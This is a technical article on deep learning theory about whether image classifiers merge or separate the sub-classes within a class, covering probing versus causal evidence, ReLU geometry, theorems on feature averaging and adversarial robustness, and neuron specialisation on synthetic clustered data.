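# Sub-class processing inside deep networks: whether the modes of one class are kept apart or merged

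## Classes, sub-classes and the limits of a single linear map

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "flower", "tree" or "fish". Most are now deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled examples. A single label usually covers many kinds of picture. Photographs labelled "flower" may show roses, orchids, sunflowers or tulips, and a close-up of a red rose has little in common, pixel for pixel, with a spray of white orchids. To give both the same label, the network could use separate internal computations for roses and orchids, or it could process them alike from an early stage. Its accuracy alone does not reveal which it does.

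Here, a class is the set of inputs that share one training label. A sub-class is a named part of a class whose label the network never receives in training, such as roses within flowers. A mode is a cluster of similar inputs within one class, whether or not it has a name. Red roses seen from above might form a mode, and two sub-classes that look alike might share one. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) takes the flower example from CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small images. Its 100 fine categories are grouped into 20 superclasses, and the superclass "flowers" contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. A researcher can train a network on the superclass labels alone, then use the fine labels to check what the network did with the sub-classes.

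A deep network computes its answer in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A picture's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations it produces there. The final layer turns the last representation into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest. Because roses and orchids are both labelled "flower", training does not directly reward or penalise the network for telling them apart in its intermediate layers.

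### Shared features, separate features, early merging

A network that correctly labels both roses and orchids as flowers may rely only on features that all flowers share, such as petals around a centre, so that the two sub-classes are never separated. It may instead use one set of features for roses and another for orchids and combine them only near the output, like a rule of the form "rose or orchid or tulip". Or its first layers may represent the differences between roses and orchids and the next layers remove those differences, so that most of the network's depth processes a common flower signal.

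Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, write that a network trained on superclass labels can learn either shared features or separate features for the sub-classes. They suggest that the choice depends on the data. When the sub-classes of a class have little in common visually, learning a different set of features for each may be the simplest solution. Early merging is harder to detect because it differs from the use of shared features only in the layers before the merge. After that point, the modes of the class have nearly the same representation in both cases. A network could also combine these strategies by sharing its petal detectors, keeping separate detectors for overall shape, and merging some pairs of sub-classes sooner than others.

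### Decodable, clustered, or routed separately

Different kinds of evidence about sub-classes support different claims. Sub-class information is decodable at a layer if some procedure can recover "rose" or "orchid" from that layer's representation. The usual procedure is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's representations with sub-class names as labels. Sub-classes form clusters if the roses lie close together and away from the orchids, so that an algorithm can find the groups without labels. The network has separate pathways if the units and connections that cause its answer for roses differ from those that cause its answer for orchids.

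Two made-up examples show how these differ. Suppose flowers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with roses below 0.5 and orchids above. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 separates them perfectly, but they don't form clusters because there is no gap between them. Now suppose every rose is at (1, 1), every orchid is at (1, −1), and the flower score is the first coordinate. Each sub-class is a single point, so the clusters are as tight as possible, and a probe that reads the second coordinate is always right. But the score ignores that coordinate, so it is computed the same way for roses and orchids.

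The same gaps appear in real networks. Nguyen and Kornblith trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on superclass labels, then ran a sub-class probe and a clustering algorithm on successive layers. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while cluster quality went up and down. The gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses is even larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a representation can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the example of models that encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises amnesic probing, a method of Elazar and colleagues in which the experimenter deletes the information that a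 probe has found and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. High probe accuracy did not guarantee that the deletion would affect behaviour.

Probes can also err in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, image networks that process a picture as a series of patches or "tokens", on counting objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those activations no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. Many researchers therefore ask for both reliable decoding and a predictable change in behaviour after an intervention, a position that *Representation biases* (2025) calls pragmatic. For flowers, the intervention would be to switch off the supposed rose units and check that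 the network then fails on roses but still recognises orchids.

### What one matrix can do

The simplest classifier has no hidden layers. It multiplies the input x by a fixed matrix W, adds a constant vector c and picks the class with the largest entry in Wx + c. Each row of W acts as a template for one class, and the corresponding entry measures how well the input matches it. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of the notes for a Stanford course, gives an example of a class with two modes. The training pictures contain horses that face left and horses that face right, so the single template for "horse" has two heads.

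The deeper restriction is that the region a linear classifier assigns to a class must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Along such a line, the class's lead over any rival changes at a constant rate, so if the lead is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between. If examples of another class lie between two modes of a class, no choice of W and c can classify every example correctly. The hard cases that Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) list in the 2026 edition of the same Stanford course include a class with three modes against everything else, a ring around the origin, and a class that fills two opposite quadrants of the plane.

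A linear map inside a network can keep modes apart or merge them, but it can merge them only by deleting a direction for all inputs. It sends p and q to outputs that differ by W(p − q), because the constant cancels. These outputs coincide only if p − q lies in the null space of W, the set of directions that W sends to zero. If colour were the only difference between a rose and an orchid, a matrix that merged them would also erase the colour of every car and traffic light.

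Adding more linear layers does not help. Two in a row compute W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, and W₂W₁ is a single matrix. A linear layer also cannot make classes linearly separable if they were not already. If some weights v separate the classes after the map W, then the weights Wᵀv already separate them before it. In *Neural Networks*, a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson and Fouhey (2021) show what the ReLU changes, using a layer whose two neurons divide a plane into four parts. Where both neurons are active, the layer keeps the points distinct. Where only one is active, it flattens the points onto an axis, and where neither is active, it sends them all to the origin. A single ReLU layer can therefore merge points in one part of the input space and keep them apart in another.

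### An example in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number, and class A has two modes, at x = −2 and x = 2, with class B between them at x = 0. Any linear score s(x) = wx + c satisfies s(0) = ½(s(−2) + s(2)), so a threshold that puts both modes of A on one side also puts B there. A linear map also can't merge the modes of A while keeping B separate, because wx takes the same value at −2 and 2 only if w = 0, and then B has that value too.

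Two ReLU neurons solve the problem. Let h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−x − 1), and let the output be f(x) = h₁ + h₂.

| Input x | Class | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output f(x) | Slope of f at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |

With a threshold at ½, the output classifies all three points correctly, and the region for class A has two separate pieces, x < −1.5 and x > 1.5. The hidden layer keeps the two modes of class A separate, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum is a linear map, and it merges the modes because their difference, (1, −1), lies in its null space. The difference between either mode and class B does not. The nonlinear step has moved the points to positions where a linear map can merge the two modes without merging them with class B.

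This network's pathways are also causally separate. Setting h₁ to zero changes the label of x = 2 to class B but leaves the label of x = −2 unchanged. A probe can identify the mode from the hidden layer but not from the output, where both modes give 1. The network is the smallest example of the strategy of keeping features separate and combining them late.

The example needs two hidden neurons for its one input. The output of a chain of single ReLU neurons can only rise or only fall as x grows, so it could never go from high to low and back to high. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that, in general, a ReLU network can assign disconnected regions to a class only if at least one layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. It also credits Makhoul and colleagues (1989) with proving that two layers are enough.

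### A different linear map in each region

The slopes in the table are an instance of a general fact about ReLU networks. For a given input, each neuron is either on, and passes its value, or off, and gives zero. One can therefore replace the ReLU by a diagonal matrix D(x), with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A network with one hidden layer becomes

f(x) = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = A(x)x + b(x),

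where A(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ and b(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂ (the matrix A(x) has nothing to do with class A). In the example, A(x) is +1 near the right-hand mode and −1 near the left-hand one, and b(x) is −1 at both. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, prove that the same form holds for a large family of deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, provided that their activation and pooling functions are built from linear pieces and convex. Their theory treats each layer as a spline, a function made of simple pieces joined together, and researchers still build on it, as *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) does.

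Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret the formula as template matching. A linear classifier uses the same template for a class on every picture, whereas a deep network's template for each class depends on the picture. A deep network could in principle match a rose against one template for the class "flower" and an orchid against another.

A network may be able to process sub-classes separately without doing so. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the on/off states of all neurons as a string of ones and zeros, which identifies both a region of the input space and a pathway through the layers. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so in a large network even two photographs of roses may well fall into different regions. Different strings for a rose and an orchid would then be weak evidence that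 the network processes the two sub-classes separately. Black and colleagues expect nearby regions to have similar linear maps, so it is more informative to measure how much the maps differ and check whether the large differences fall between sub-classes.

A network can merge two modes even when their local maps differ greatly. If one neuron with the activation function |x|, which the theory of Balestriero and Baraniuk also covers, replaces the two ReLU neurons in the example, the outputs are 2, 0 and 2. The slopes are still −1 and +1, but the two modes have the same representation from the first layer on, and removing the neuron destroys the answer for both. A researcher who compared only the slopes would wrongly conclude that the network processes the modes separately.

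The convexity limit also applies to the last layer, which is a linear classifier acting on the last representation. The earlier layers therefore have to map each class into a convex region of that representation, whatever its shape in pixel space. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured the convexity of class regions in models for images, audio, text, human activity and medical images. They found approximately convex regions in all five fields, and further training on the labels generally made the regions more convex. This result does not show whether the modes of a class are merged, because a convex region can contain either one tight cluster or two at opposite ends.

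### When a linear readout is already enough

A linear classifier can recognise different modes of a class with a single template when the modes point in orthogonal directions. Suppose roses sit at (1, 0, 0, 0), orchids at (0, 1, 0, 0), oaks at (0, 0, 1, 0) and pines at (0, 0, 0, 1), and the classes are "flower" and "tree". The template (1, 1, −1, −1) gives +1 for both flowers and −1 for both trees. Adding the modes of one class and subtracting those of the other gives a working template for any number of orthogonal modes of unit length. Such cases are not unusual, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Johnson and Fouhey's statement that one template per class cannot recognise different modes of a class is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it holds when another class lies between the modes.

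A nonlinear network can solve this easy problem in more than one way. One network has four hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(x₄), and its output adds the first two and subtracts the other two, so each sub-class has its own neuron. A second network has only two hidden neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, and its output is their difference. Roses and orchids both have the hidden representation (1, 0) in this network, and since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, it computes the same function as the linear template. The two networks give identical scores on all four sub-classes, so we can't distinguish them by their accuracy or by the linear separability of the data. The second network is a simple case of feature averaging, where each neuron responds to the average of a class's modes instead of to one mode. Which kind of solution a network reaches depends on the course of training.

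## Proofs about small networks: when training separates modes and when it averages them

In a network with one hidden layer, theorists can track every weight during training and, for some kinds of data, prove where the weights end up. Much of this work uses a larger version of the example with roses, orchids, oaks and pines, where the network can label inputs correctly either with separate neurons for the modes of a class or with neurons that average them. Which solution training reaches depends on the activation function, the starting weights and the details of training.

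### The multi-cluster model

The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions. Cluster j has a centre μⱼ of length √d, and the centres are orthogonal. Each example is a centre plus random noise. About half of the clusters have the label +1 and the rest have −1, and the network is trained with only these two labels. For example, if +1 means "flower" and −1 means "tree", roses and orchids could be two positive clusters, and oaks and pines two negative ones.

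*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) and *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) prove most of what follows. *The Double-Edged Sword* also allows centres that are only nearly orthogonal. In *Feature Averaging*, the noise is about as long as the centres, but it spreads over all d directions, so little of it points along any one centre. For d = 10,000, the inner product of a rose with the rose centre is about 10,000, and the noise typically changes it by about 100.

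The network computes f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x + bᵣ) and classifies x as "flower" if f(x) is positive. We call a neuron with a positive output weight aᵣ a flower neuron, because it can only add evidence for "flower", and a neuron with a negative aᵣ a tree neuron.

### One neuron for each cluster

Frei and colleagues show that a network with a separate neuron for every cluster solves the problem. Their network is

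f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2),

where yⱼ is the label of cluster j. At its own centre, a neuron's input is 4 − 2 = 2. At every other centre it is −2, so the neuron is off. These are separate pathways in the causal sense. Without the rose neuron, the network gives no answer for roses, but its answers for orchids do not change.

This network is also robust, meaning that only large changes to an input make it give the wrong label. Many trained networks can be fooled by small, deliberately chosen changes, known as adversarial perturbations. Two centres are √(2d) apart, so the point halfway between a rose centre and an oak centre is √(d/2) from each, and no classifier can guarantee the right label for both beyond that distance. Without noise, the network of Frei and colleagues reaches this limit, because a perturbation must be longer than √(d/2) to turn its output from positive to negative. A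 length of √d/2 is enough to bring the output down to zero, where the network has no preference. For noisy data, Frei and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee of √d/8.

### What averaging costs

The alternative needs only two neurons. Let u₊ be the sum of the flower centres and u₋ the sum of the tree centres. The averaged network is

f(x) = ReLU(u₊·x) − ReLU(u₋·x).

At any flower centre, the first term is d and the second is zero. At any tree centre it is the other way round. The network therefore labels every centre correctly.

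Its weakness is that every cluster's direction affects the answer for every input. To change the answer for a rose, an adversary can subtract ε times each flower centre and add ε times each tree centre. If half of the k centres are in each class, the first term falls from d to d − εkd/2 and the second rises from 0 to εkd/2, so they are equal when ε = 1/k. The perturbation consists of k orthogonal pieces of length ε√d, so its total length at that point is √(d/k). It can be this short because, for a fixed ε, its effect on the output grows in proportion to k, while its length grows only in proportion to √k.

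The table gives the lengths for d = 10,000 and k = 20, without noise. The middle row is for a network with one neuron ReLU(μⱼ·x) per cluster but without the threshold of −2.

| Network | Perturbation needed to reverse the answer | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per cluster, with threshold | √(d/2) | 71 |
| One neuron per cluster, no threshold | √(d/(k/2 + 1)) | 30 |
| Averaged | √(d/k) | 22 |

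The averaged network does worst, and its disadvantage grows with the number of clusters. With k = 200, a perturbation of length 7 would be enough to fool it. But separate neurons provide little protection without a threshold. The ten tree neurons all respond weakly to a perturbation that contains a little of each tree centre, and their responses add up. The threshold blocks these weak responses. One therefore can't infer averaging from fragility alone, because a network with a separate neuron for every sub-class may also be easy to fool.

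### Gradient descent reaches the average

Both networks classify the data correctly, so we need to know which one training finds. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Frei and colleagues study the limit of infinitely small steps and unlimited training time. They use an earlier theorem about networks of this kind, which states that once the loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a margin problem. The margin problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

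Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every such point classifies new examples well but fails under a perturbation whose length is at most a constant times √(d/k), provided each class has a fixed share of the clusters. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on nearly all inputs and on every network that training might reach. The result holds for any width, so adding neurons does not help. The result requires weak noise or very many dimensions. For orthogonal centres with d = 10,000 and k = 20, their condition holds only if the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate is below about 0.013.

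That theorem shows that the trained network is fragile but does not describe its neurons. Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that the network converges to the averaged one, and Li and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture. Li and colleagues fix the output weights at +1/m for m flower neurons and −1/m for m tree neurons, and train the first layer by gradient descent. After enough steps, the weights of every flower neuron are close to the same multiple of u₊, and those of every tree neuron are close to the same multiple of u₋. The network labels almost all new examples correctly, but a perturbation on the order of √(d/k) changes its answer on almost all of them.

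In this setting, modes merge in the first hidden layer. Every flower neuron responds nearly equally to a rose centre and an orchid centre, so the two sub-classes share a pathway and have nearly the same representation. The proof bounds the remaining differences but doesn't show that they are zero, so a sensitive probe might still be able to tell roses from orchids.

The proof assumes that the centres are exactly orthogonal and equally long, and that the learning rate (the size of each step) and the starting weights are very small. It also requires, up to constant factors, at least k¹⁰ dimensions and k⁷ training examples. For 20 clusters, k¹⁰ is about 10¹³, far more than the number of pixels in any photograph. Experiments suggest that many of these conditions are needed only for the proof. Li and colleagues found averaging with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples. It persisted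 when they raised the number of examples to 50,000, made the centres slightly correlated or gave them lengths that differed by more than a factor of two. In their tests, averaging did require the small learning rate and small starting weights.

### Why the clusters add up in a ReLU neuron

The proof follows how strongly a neuron responds to each centre. For a flower neuron with weights w, let cⱼ = w·μⱼ be its response to the centre of flower cluster j. If we ignore small terms from the noise, one step of gradient descent increases cⱼ by

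(ηd/nm) Σᵢ gᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, n is the number of training examples, and the sum runs over the examples in cluster j for which the neuron is on. The factor gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^qᵢ) comes from the logistic loss that Li and colleagues use. Here qᵢ is the network's score for example i, counted as positive if it is on the correct side, so examples that the network already classifies confidently have little influence.

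The formula doesn't include the current size of cⱼ. A neuron that responds twice as strongly to roses as to orchids gets no extra push towards roses, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 wherever it is on. The responses could still grow apart if the neuron were on for roses and off for orchids, or if gᵢ differed between the clusters, but Li and colleagues show that neither happens.

The first gradient step switches every flower neuron on for all flower examples. In the 10-cluster experiment, a neuron's initial responses are only about 0.0008 in size, because the starting weights are tiny. Partly because of the noise, a neuron is on at the start for some examples of nearly every cluster, on average for half of them. These examples pull the neuron's weights towards their cluster's centre, which by the formula raises its response to the whole cluster by about 0.015. This increase is about 20 times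 the size of the initial responses, so it overrides the random differences between neurons. If the on/off pattern stayed frozen at its random starting state, each neuron would instead learn an uneven mixture of clusters, weighted by the number of examples for which it happened to be on.

After that, the loss keeps the clusters in balance. If the network's scores for orchids fall behind those for roses, the factor gᵢ becomes larger for orchids, and their scores catch up. All the flower clusters therefore contribute about equally to every flower neuron. Training on tree examples lowers a flower neuron's response to trees until the neuron is off for them, so trees contribute almost nothing.

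### Training on the cluster labels

Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent finds separate features when the network is trained on cluster labels. Their second network has k outputs, one per cluster, and each output has its own small group of neurons. After training, the weights of each neuron point towards the centre of its cluster. To classify an input as a flower or a tree, they add up the probabilities of all the flower clusters and subtract those of the tree clusters. This classifier withstands perturbations up to a constant times √d, the best possible order of magnitude. The constant in the proof is 1/10, so the guarantee exceeds √(d/k) only when there are more than 100 clusters.

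The architecture helps separate the clusters, since it assigns neurons to them before training starts. But the detailed labels and the architecture together do not guarantee separation. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the neuron for cluster j has weights equal to μⱼ plus the sum of all centres in its class. The rose neuron's response is 2d to a rose centre and d to an orchid centre. The correct neuron always has the largest output, so the network classifies every cluster correctly, yet each neuron responds to the whole class and the network is as fragile as the averaged one. This solution has nearly perfect accuracy and a training loss close to zero, but gradient descent from small weights does not reach it.

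### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the first five classes into one and the last five into another, so that the original classes became hidden sub-classes. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network already trained on CIFAR-10, with a small ReLU network of 30 hidden neurons, and trained only this new part. They defined the "centre" of each original class as its mean representation in the layer below.

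With the two merged labels, the weights in each half of the new hidden layer were about equally aligned with all five centres of their class. For comparison, a perfect average of five orthogonal centres of equal length has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. With the ten original labels, each group of neurons aligned mainly with one centre. The results were similar with 1,000 hidden neurons on top of CLIP, a network trained on images and text, whose representations of CIFAR-10 pictures fall into roughly orthogonal clusters.

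These experiments support the theorem only for the last layers of a network. The frozen layers below had already separated the sub-classes, and the trainable layers then averaged them. A network trained from the start on only the merged labels might never produce well-separated centres, or it might keep its sub-classes apart for other reasons.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained whole ResNet-18 networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, they used the same two merged classes. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the merged classes were odd and even numbers. They compared networks trained on two labels with networks trained on ten, and turned the ten outputs into a two-way answer by adding the scores for one merged class and subtracting those for the other. As the perturbations grew, the networks trained on ten labels stayed more accurate on both data sets, whether the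 limit was on the total length of the perturbation or on the largest change to any one pixel.

Averaging would explain this difference, but other effects of more detailed labels might too. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the neurons of these fully trained networks responded to averages. The earlier arithmetic also shows that a network with separate neurons can be fragile.

They found more direct evidence with their synthetic clusters, by training a wider network on perturbed inputs instead of giving it cluster labels. This adversarial training made the neurons more specific to single clusters, though less so than training on cluster labels did. Training with perturbations of length 40 gave the most robust network. Half the distance between centres in that experiment is √(3,072/2), or about 39, so the best training perturbations were about as long as any classifier could withstand.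 The averaged network would fail at about 18, so averaging is no longer a good solution once the training loss includes perturbations of that size.

### A network that keeps its clusters apart

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, prove a result that seems to show the opposite. They wanted to explain why a network trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes still had distinct groups for the original classes in its last layer. Their Theorem 7.1 concerns four clusters with orthogonal centres, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. A network with one hidden layer trains on these labels alone. After a certain number of steps, the hidden representations of two examples from the same cluster are much closer together than those of two examples from different clusters with the same label.

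The main change from the networks above is the activation function. It equals z³/3 when z is between −1 and 1, and continues as a straight line of slope 1 on either side. Unlike a ReLU, it can output negative values. All output weights are fixed at 1, so a positive response from a neuron counts toward the label +1 and a negative response toward −1. The loss is also simpler than the logistic loss, because its gradient with respect to the network's output has the same size for every example, however well the network already classifies it.

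During the training that the theorem covers, the neurons' responses stay in the cubic range, where the slope at a response of z is z². A neuron's response to the centre of a +1 cluster then grows at a rate proportional to z², so a strong response grows faster than a weak one. Suppose a neuron starts with a response of 0.2 to roses and 0.1 to orchids. The table compares the two activation functions, without noise and with time scaled so that the growth rate equals the slope.

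| Time | Cubic, then linear: roses / orchids | ReLU: roses / orchids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 / 0.17 | 4.2 / 4.1 |
| 9 | 6 / 1 | 9.2 / 9.1 |
| 100 | 97 / 92 | 100.2 / 100.1 |

In the ReLU neuron, both responses grow by the same amount, so the initial difference soon becomes negligible relative to their size. In the cubic neuron, the ratio of the rose response to the orchid response rises from 2 to 6 by time 4, because the rose response grows more at each step. This is a simple form of winner-take-most, in which a neuron becomes specific to the modes it already responds to most strongly.

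Once both responses have passed 1, however, the slope is the same for both, and their ratio drifts back towards 1. With this activation function and a loss whose gradient never reaches zero, a neuron that starts out positive on both clusters would eventually average them. The theorem doesn't cover this later stage of training.

By contrast, a neuron that starts out positive on roses and negative on orchids remains a rose neuron. Its response to roses grows without limit. Since z² is never negative, training also pushes its response to orchids upwards, but the push fades as the response approaches zero. A response that starts at −0.1 has risen only to about −0.009 by time 100. With random starting weights, about half of the neurons start with opposite signs on the two clusters.

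Yang and colleagues use these neurons in their proof. They show that with high probability at least an eighth of all neurons start out clearly positive on one cluster and negative on the other, and that training preserves these signs, which is enough to keep the clusters apart in the hidden layer. They do not prove that one cluster comes to dominate in every neuron, although the growth rule makes this likely for neurons with a large initial difference.

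Random weights would also give the two clusters different hidden representations before any training, because the noise vectors in this model are much shorter than the cluster centres. The theorem therefore shows that training on merged labels preserves an existing distinction. It covers only clusters in the hidden layer, not the network's accuracy or the effect of removing a neuron.

Like the theorem on feature averaging, it describes a limit. The proof requires the ratio 8κ√d/τ to be at most 1/8, where κ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and τ is the length of the centres. In the example settings that Yang and colleagues give, this holds only when the dimension d exceeds 10⁹⁰. Other settings need many fewer dimensions, but the conditions are still far from those of ordinary training.

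In simulations closer to practice, they trained a two-layer network on eight clusters of 500 examples each, merged in pairs, and compared the average squared distance between merged clusters with that within a cluster. The separation increased with the number of input dimensions and the number of hidden neurons. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, had no visible effect. Moving the centres of two merged clusters closer together weakened their separation, so the network did not keep every pair of modes equally distinct.

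### How much depends on the activation function

Li's and Yang's theorems differ in more than the activation function. Yang and colleagues also use two clusters per class instead of many, relatively weaker noise, a different loss and shorter training, so comparing the two results can't show which difference matters most.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, make a cleaner comparison by keeping the clustered data and the two-layer network but replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version of it. Their analysis indicates that the neurons then tend to learn the directions of individual sub-class centres, and that the network withstands much larger perturbations than one with ReLUs. Shallow networks with the new activation functions were also much more robust in experiments on real data sets.

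The growth rule explains why. For an activation function that rises like zᵖ with p greater than 1, the slope is pzᵖ⁻¹, which increases with the response, so a neuron's early preference for one cluster reinforces itself, as in the cubic range of Yang's network. For an ordinary ReLU, p is 1 and the slope is constant. ReLUs and similar functions with a slope near 1 for large inputs are standard in image networks, so the averaging result is closer to common practice in this respect.

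### Data for which averaging fails

Training can only end in averaging when the average is a useful template, which the orthogonal centres of the multi-cluster model guarantee. If the flower clusters instead had centres μ₁ and −μ₁, and the tree clusters had μ₂ and −μ₂, both class averages would be zero, so the averaged network would output zero for every centre. No linear template would work either, for the same reason as in the one-dimensional example. Frei and Li's assumptions exclude such data because opposite centres are strongly correlated.

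Both situations probably occur with photographs. Once the first layers of a deep network have untangled the classes, its later layers may receive sub-classes that point in nearly orthogonal directions, as the CIFAR-10 pictures do in CLIP's representation. Feature averaging is most plausible in those later layers, where the network can add up its sub-classes without losing accuracy. None of these theorems covers how the earlier layers learn, so they do not predict at what depth a network trained only on class labels would merge its modes, or whether the sub-classes would ever become distinct enough to average.

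## Synthetic data with known clusters: how single neurons come to specialise

Li and colleagues' averaging theorem applies when noise hardly changes a neuron's response to a cluster. Carbonnelle trained a similar network on much noisier data. Each neuron he examined came to respond strongly to some clusters of a class and weakly to the rest, instead of averaging them. He had generated the clusters himself, so he could follow each neuron's response to every cluster throughout training.

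### SynthClust

Carbonnelle's dataset, SynthClust, has 30 clusters in 500 dimensions. Each cluster centre has ones in five coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √5, or about 2.2. No two centres have a one in the same coordinate, so the centres are orthogonal. Fifteen clusters form one class and fifteen the other, and we again call the classes "flower" and "tree". Each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 in every coordinate, including the 350 where every centre is zero. A typical noise vector is therefore about 8.9 long, four times the length of a centre. Each cluster has 500 training examples and 200 test examples.

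The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and one output, the probability of one of the two classes. It never receives the cluster labels. Carbonnelle trained it for 400 steps, each on all 15,000 examples. He used Layca, a variant of gradient descent that controls how far each layer's weights rotate at every step. The network reached 96.1% accuracy on the test set.

He also trained a network of the same width on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and it reached 98% accuracy. The digits serve as approximate clusters, since examples of one digit may form several groups.

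### Winner-take-most

Carbonnelle recorded the pre-activations (weighted sums before the ReLU) of 50 hidden neurons after every training step and plotted the ten neurons with the largest output weights. In each of these, the clusters of one class moved apart, as those with the highest average pre-activations rose further and those with the lowest fell. By the end of training, the pre-activations for that class had two peaks. Some neurons separated clusters of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, where neurons separated digits with the same label.

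A neuron with a positive output weight (a flower neuron) comes to respond less to some flower clusters during training. This is puzzling because a larger activation always lowers the loss on a flower example, so the gradient from a flower example that activates the neuron never favours a weaker response to that example. Carbonnelle checked the sign of the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation and found that it matched the example's class throughout training.

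His explanation begins with the random starting weights, which make each neuron respond slightly more to some clusters than to others. In the first few steps, the typical examples of a class dominate training. Once the network classifies these correctly, most of the remaining loss comes from difficult examples, whose noise makes them resemble the other class. A training step on one example also changes the neuron's response to others, so the difficult examples can weaken its response to clusters whose own labels would strengthen it. Clusters that rarely switch the neuron on are affected most, because a ReLU neuron receives no gradient from an example for which it is off. Other neurons start out responding more to different clusters, and can classify the ones that this neuron stops responding to.

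The timing fits this account. Carbonnelle called an example difficult if it had a larger inner product with the sum of the opposite class's centres than with the sum of its own class's centres. The total loss of the difficult examples rose during the first steps and matched that of the easy examples around the sixth step. The losing clusters began to fall at about the same time.

### How difficult examples can push a cluster down

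Carbonnelle's explanation is verbal, but a rough calculation (not in his thesis) shows that it can work. By his definition, about 15% of SynthClust examples are difficult. On average, a difficult rose has an inner product of about 4.75 with the rose centre, −0.25 with each of the 14 other flower centres and +0.25 with each of the 15 tree centres. With the tree terms subtracted, the small terms add up to −7.25, which outweighs the 4.75.

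When a flower neuron is on for an example, a gradient step adds a multiple of that example to the neuron's weights if it is a flower and subtracts a multiple if it is a tree. Suppose only difficult examples still affect the weights, and all of them count equally. If the neuron is on for one difficult example from every cluster, its response to the rose centre changes by 4.75 − 14 × 0.25 − 15 × 0.25 = −2.5, in units of the step size. The table compares this with a neuron that is on for only five flower clusters and five tree clusters.

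| Change in the neuron's response to | On for all 30 clusters | On for 5 flower and 5 tree clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Flower clusters for which it is on | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Flower clusters for which it is off | none in this group | −2.5 |
| Tree clusters for which it is on | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tree clusters for which it is off | none in this group | +2.5 |

If the neuron is on for every cluster, the difficult examples undo some of what it has learned about both classes. If it is on for only a few, its response to the active flower clusters grows and its response to the other flower clusters shrinks. This difference reinforces itself, because the neuron turns on for more examples in a cluster as its response to that cluster grows, and for fewer as it shrinks.

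For trees, the feedback works in the opposite direction. A silent tree cluster rises until its examples switch the neuron on, and those examples then push the cluster back down. Carbonnelle explains in the same way, but without the numbers, why each neuron separates the clusters of only one class.

The calculation leaves out the easy examples and the differences in loss among the difficult ones, so it can't predict how many clusters win. Carbonnelle presents his account as intuition, and his closing chapter describes the thesis as mainly informal arguments. His measurements establish that the clusters separate in the neurons he plotted. His ablations support the claims that difficult examples cause the separation and that the ReLU determines which clusters lose, but both remain conjecture. He did not remove neurons to test whether different clusters depend on different ones, and the high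 accuracy shows only that the network as a whole compensates for the clusters that a single neuron loses.

### Three changes that prevent specialisation

Carbonnelle repeated the experiment with one change at a time. He removed the ReLU, reduced the hidden layer to a single neuron, or lowered the noise in the training data from 0.4 to 0.1. In all three cases, winner-take-most disappeared. The hidden neurons responded to whole classes, and test accuracy fell to between 80% and 84%.

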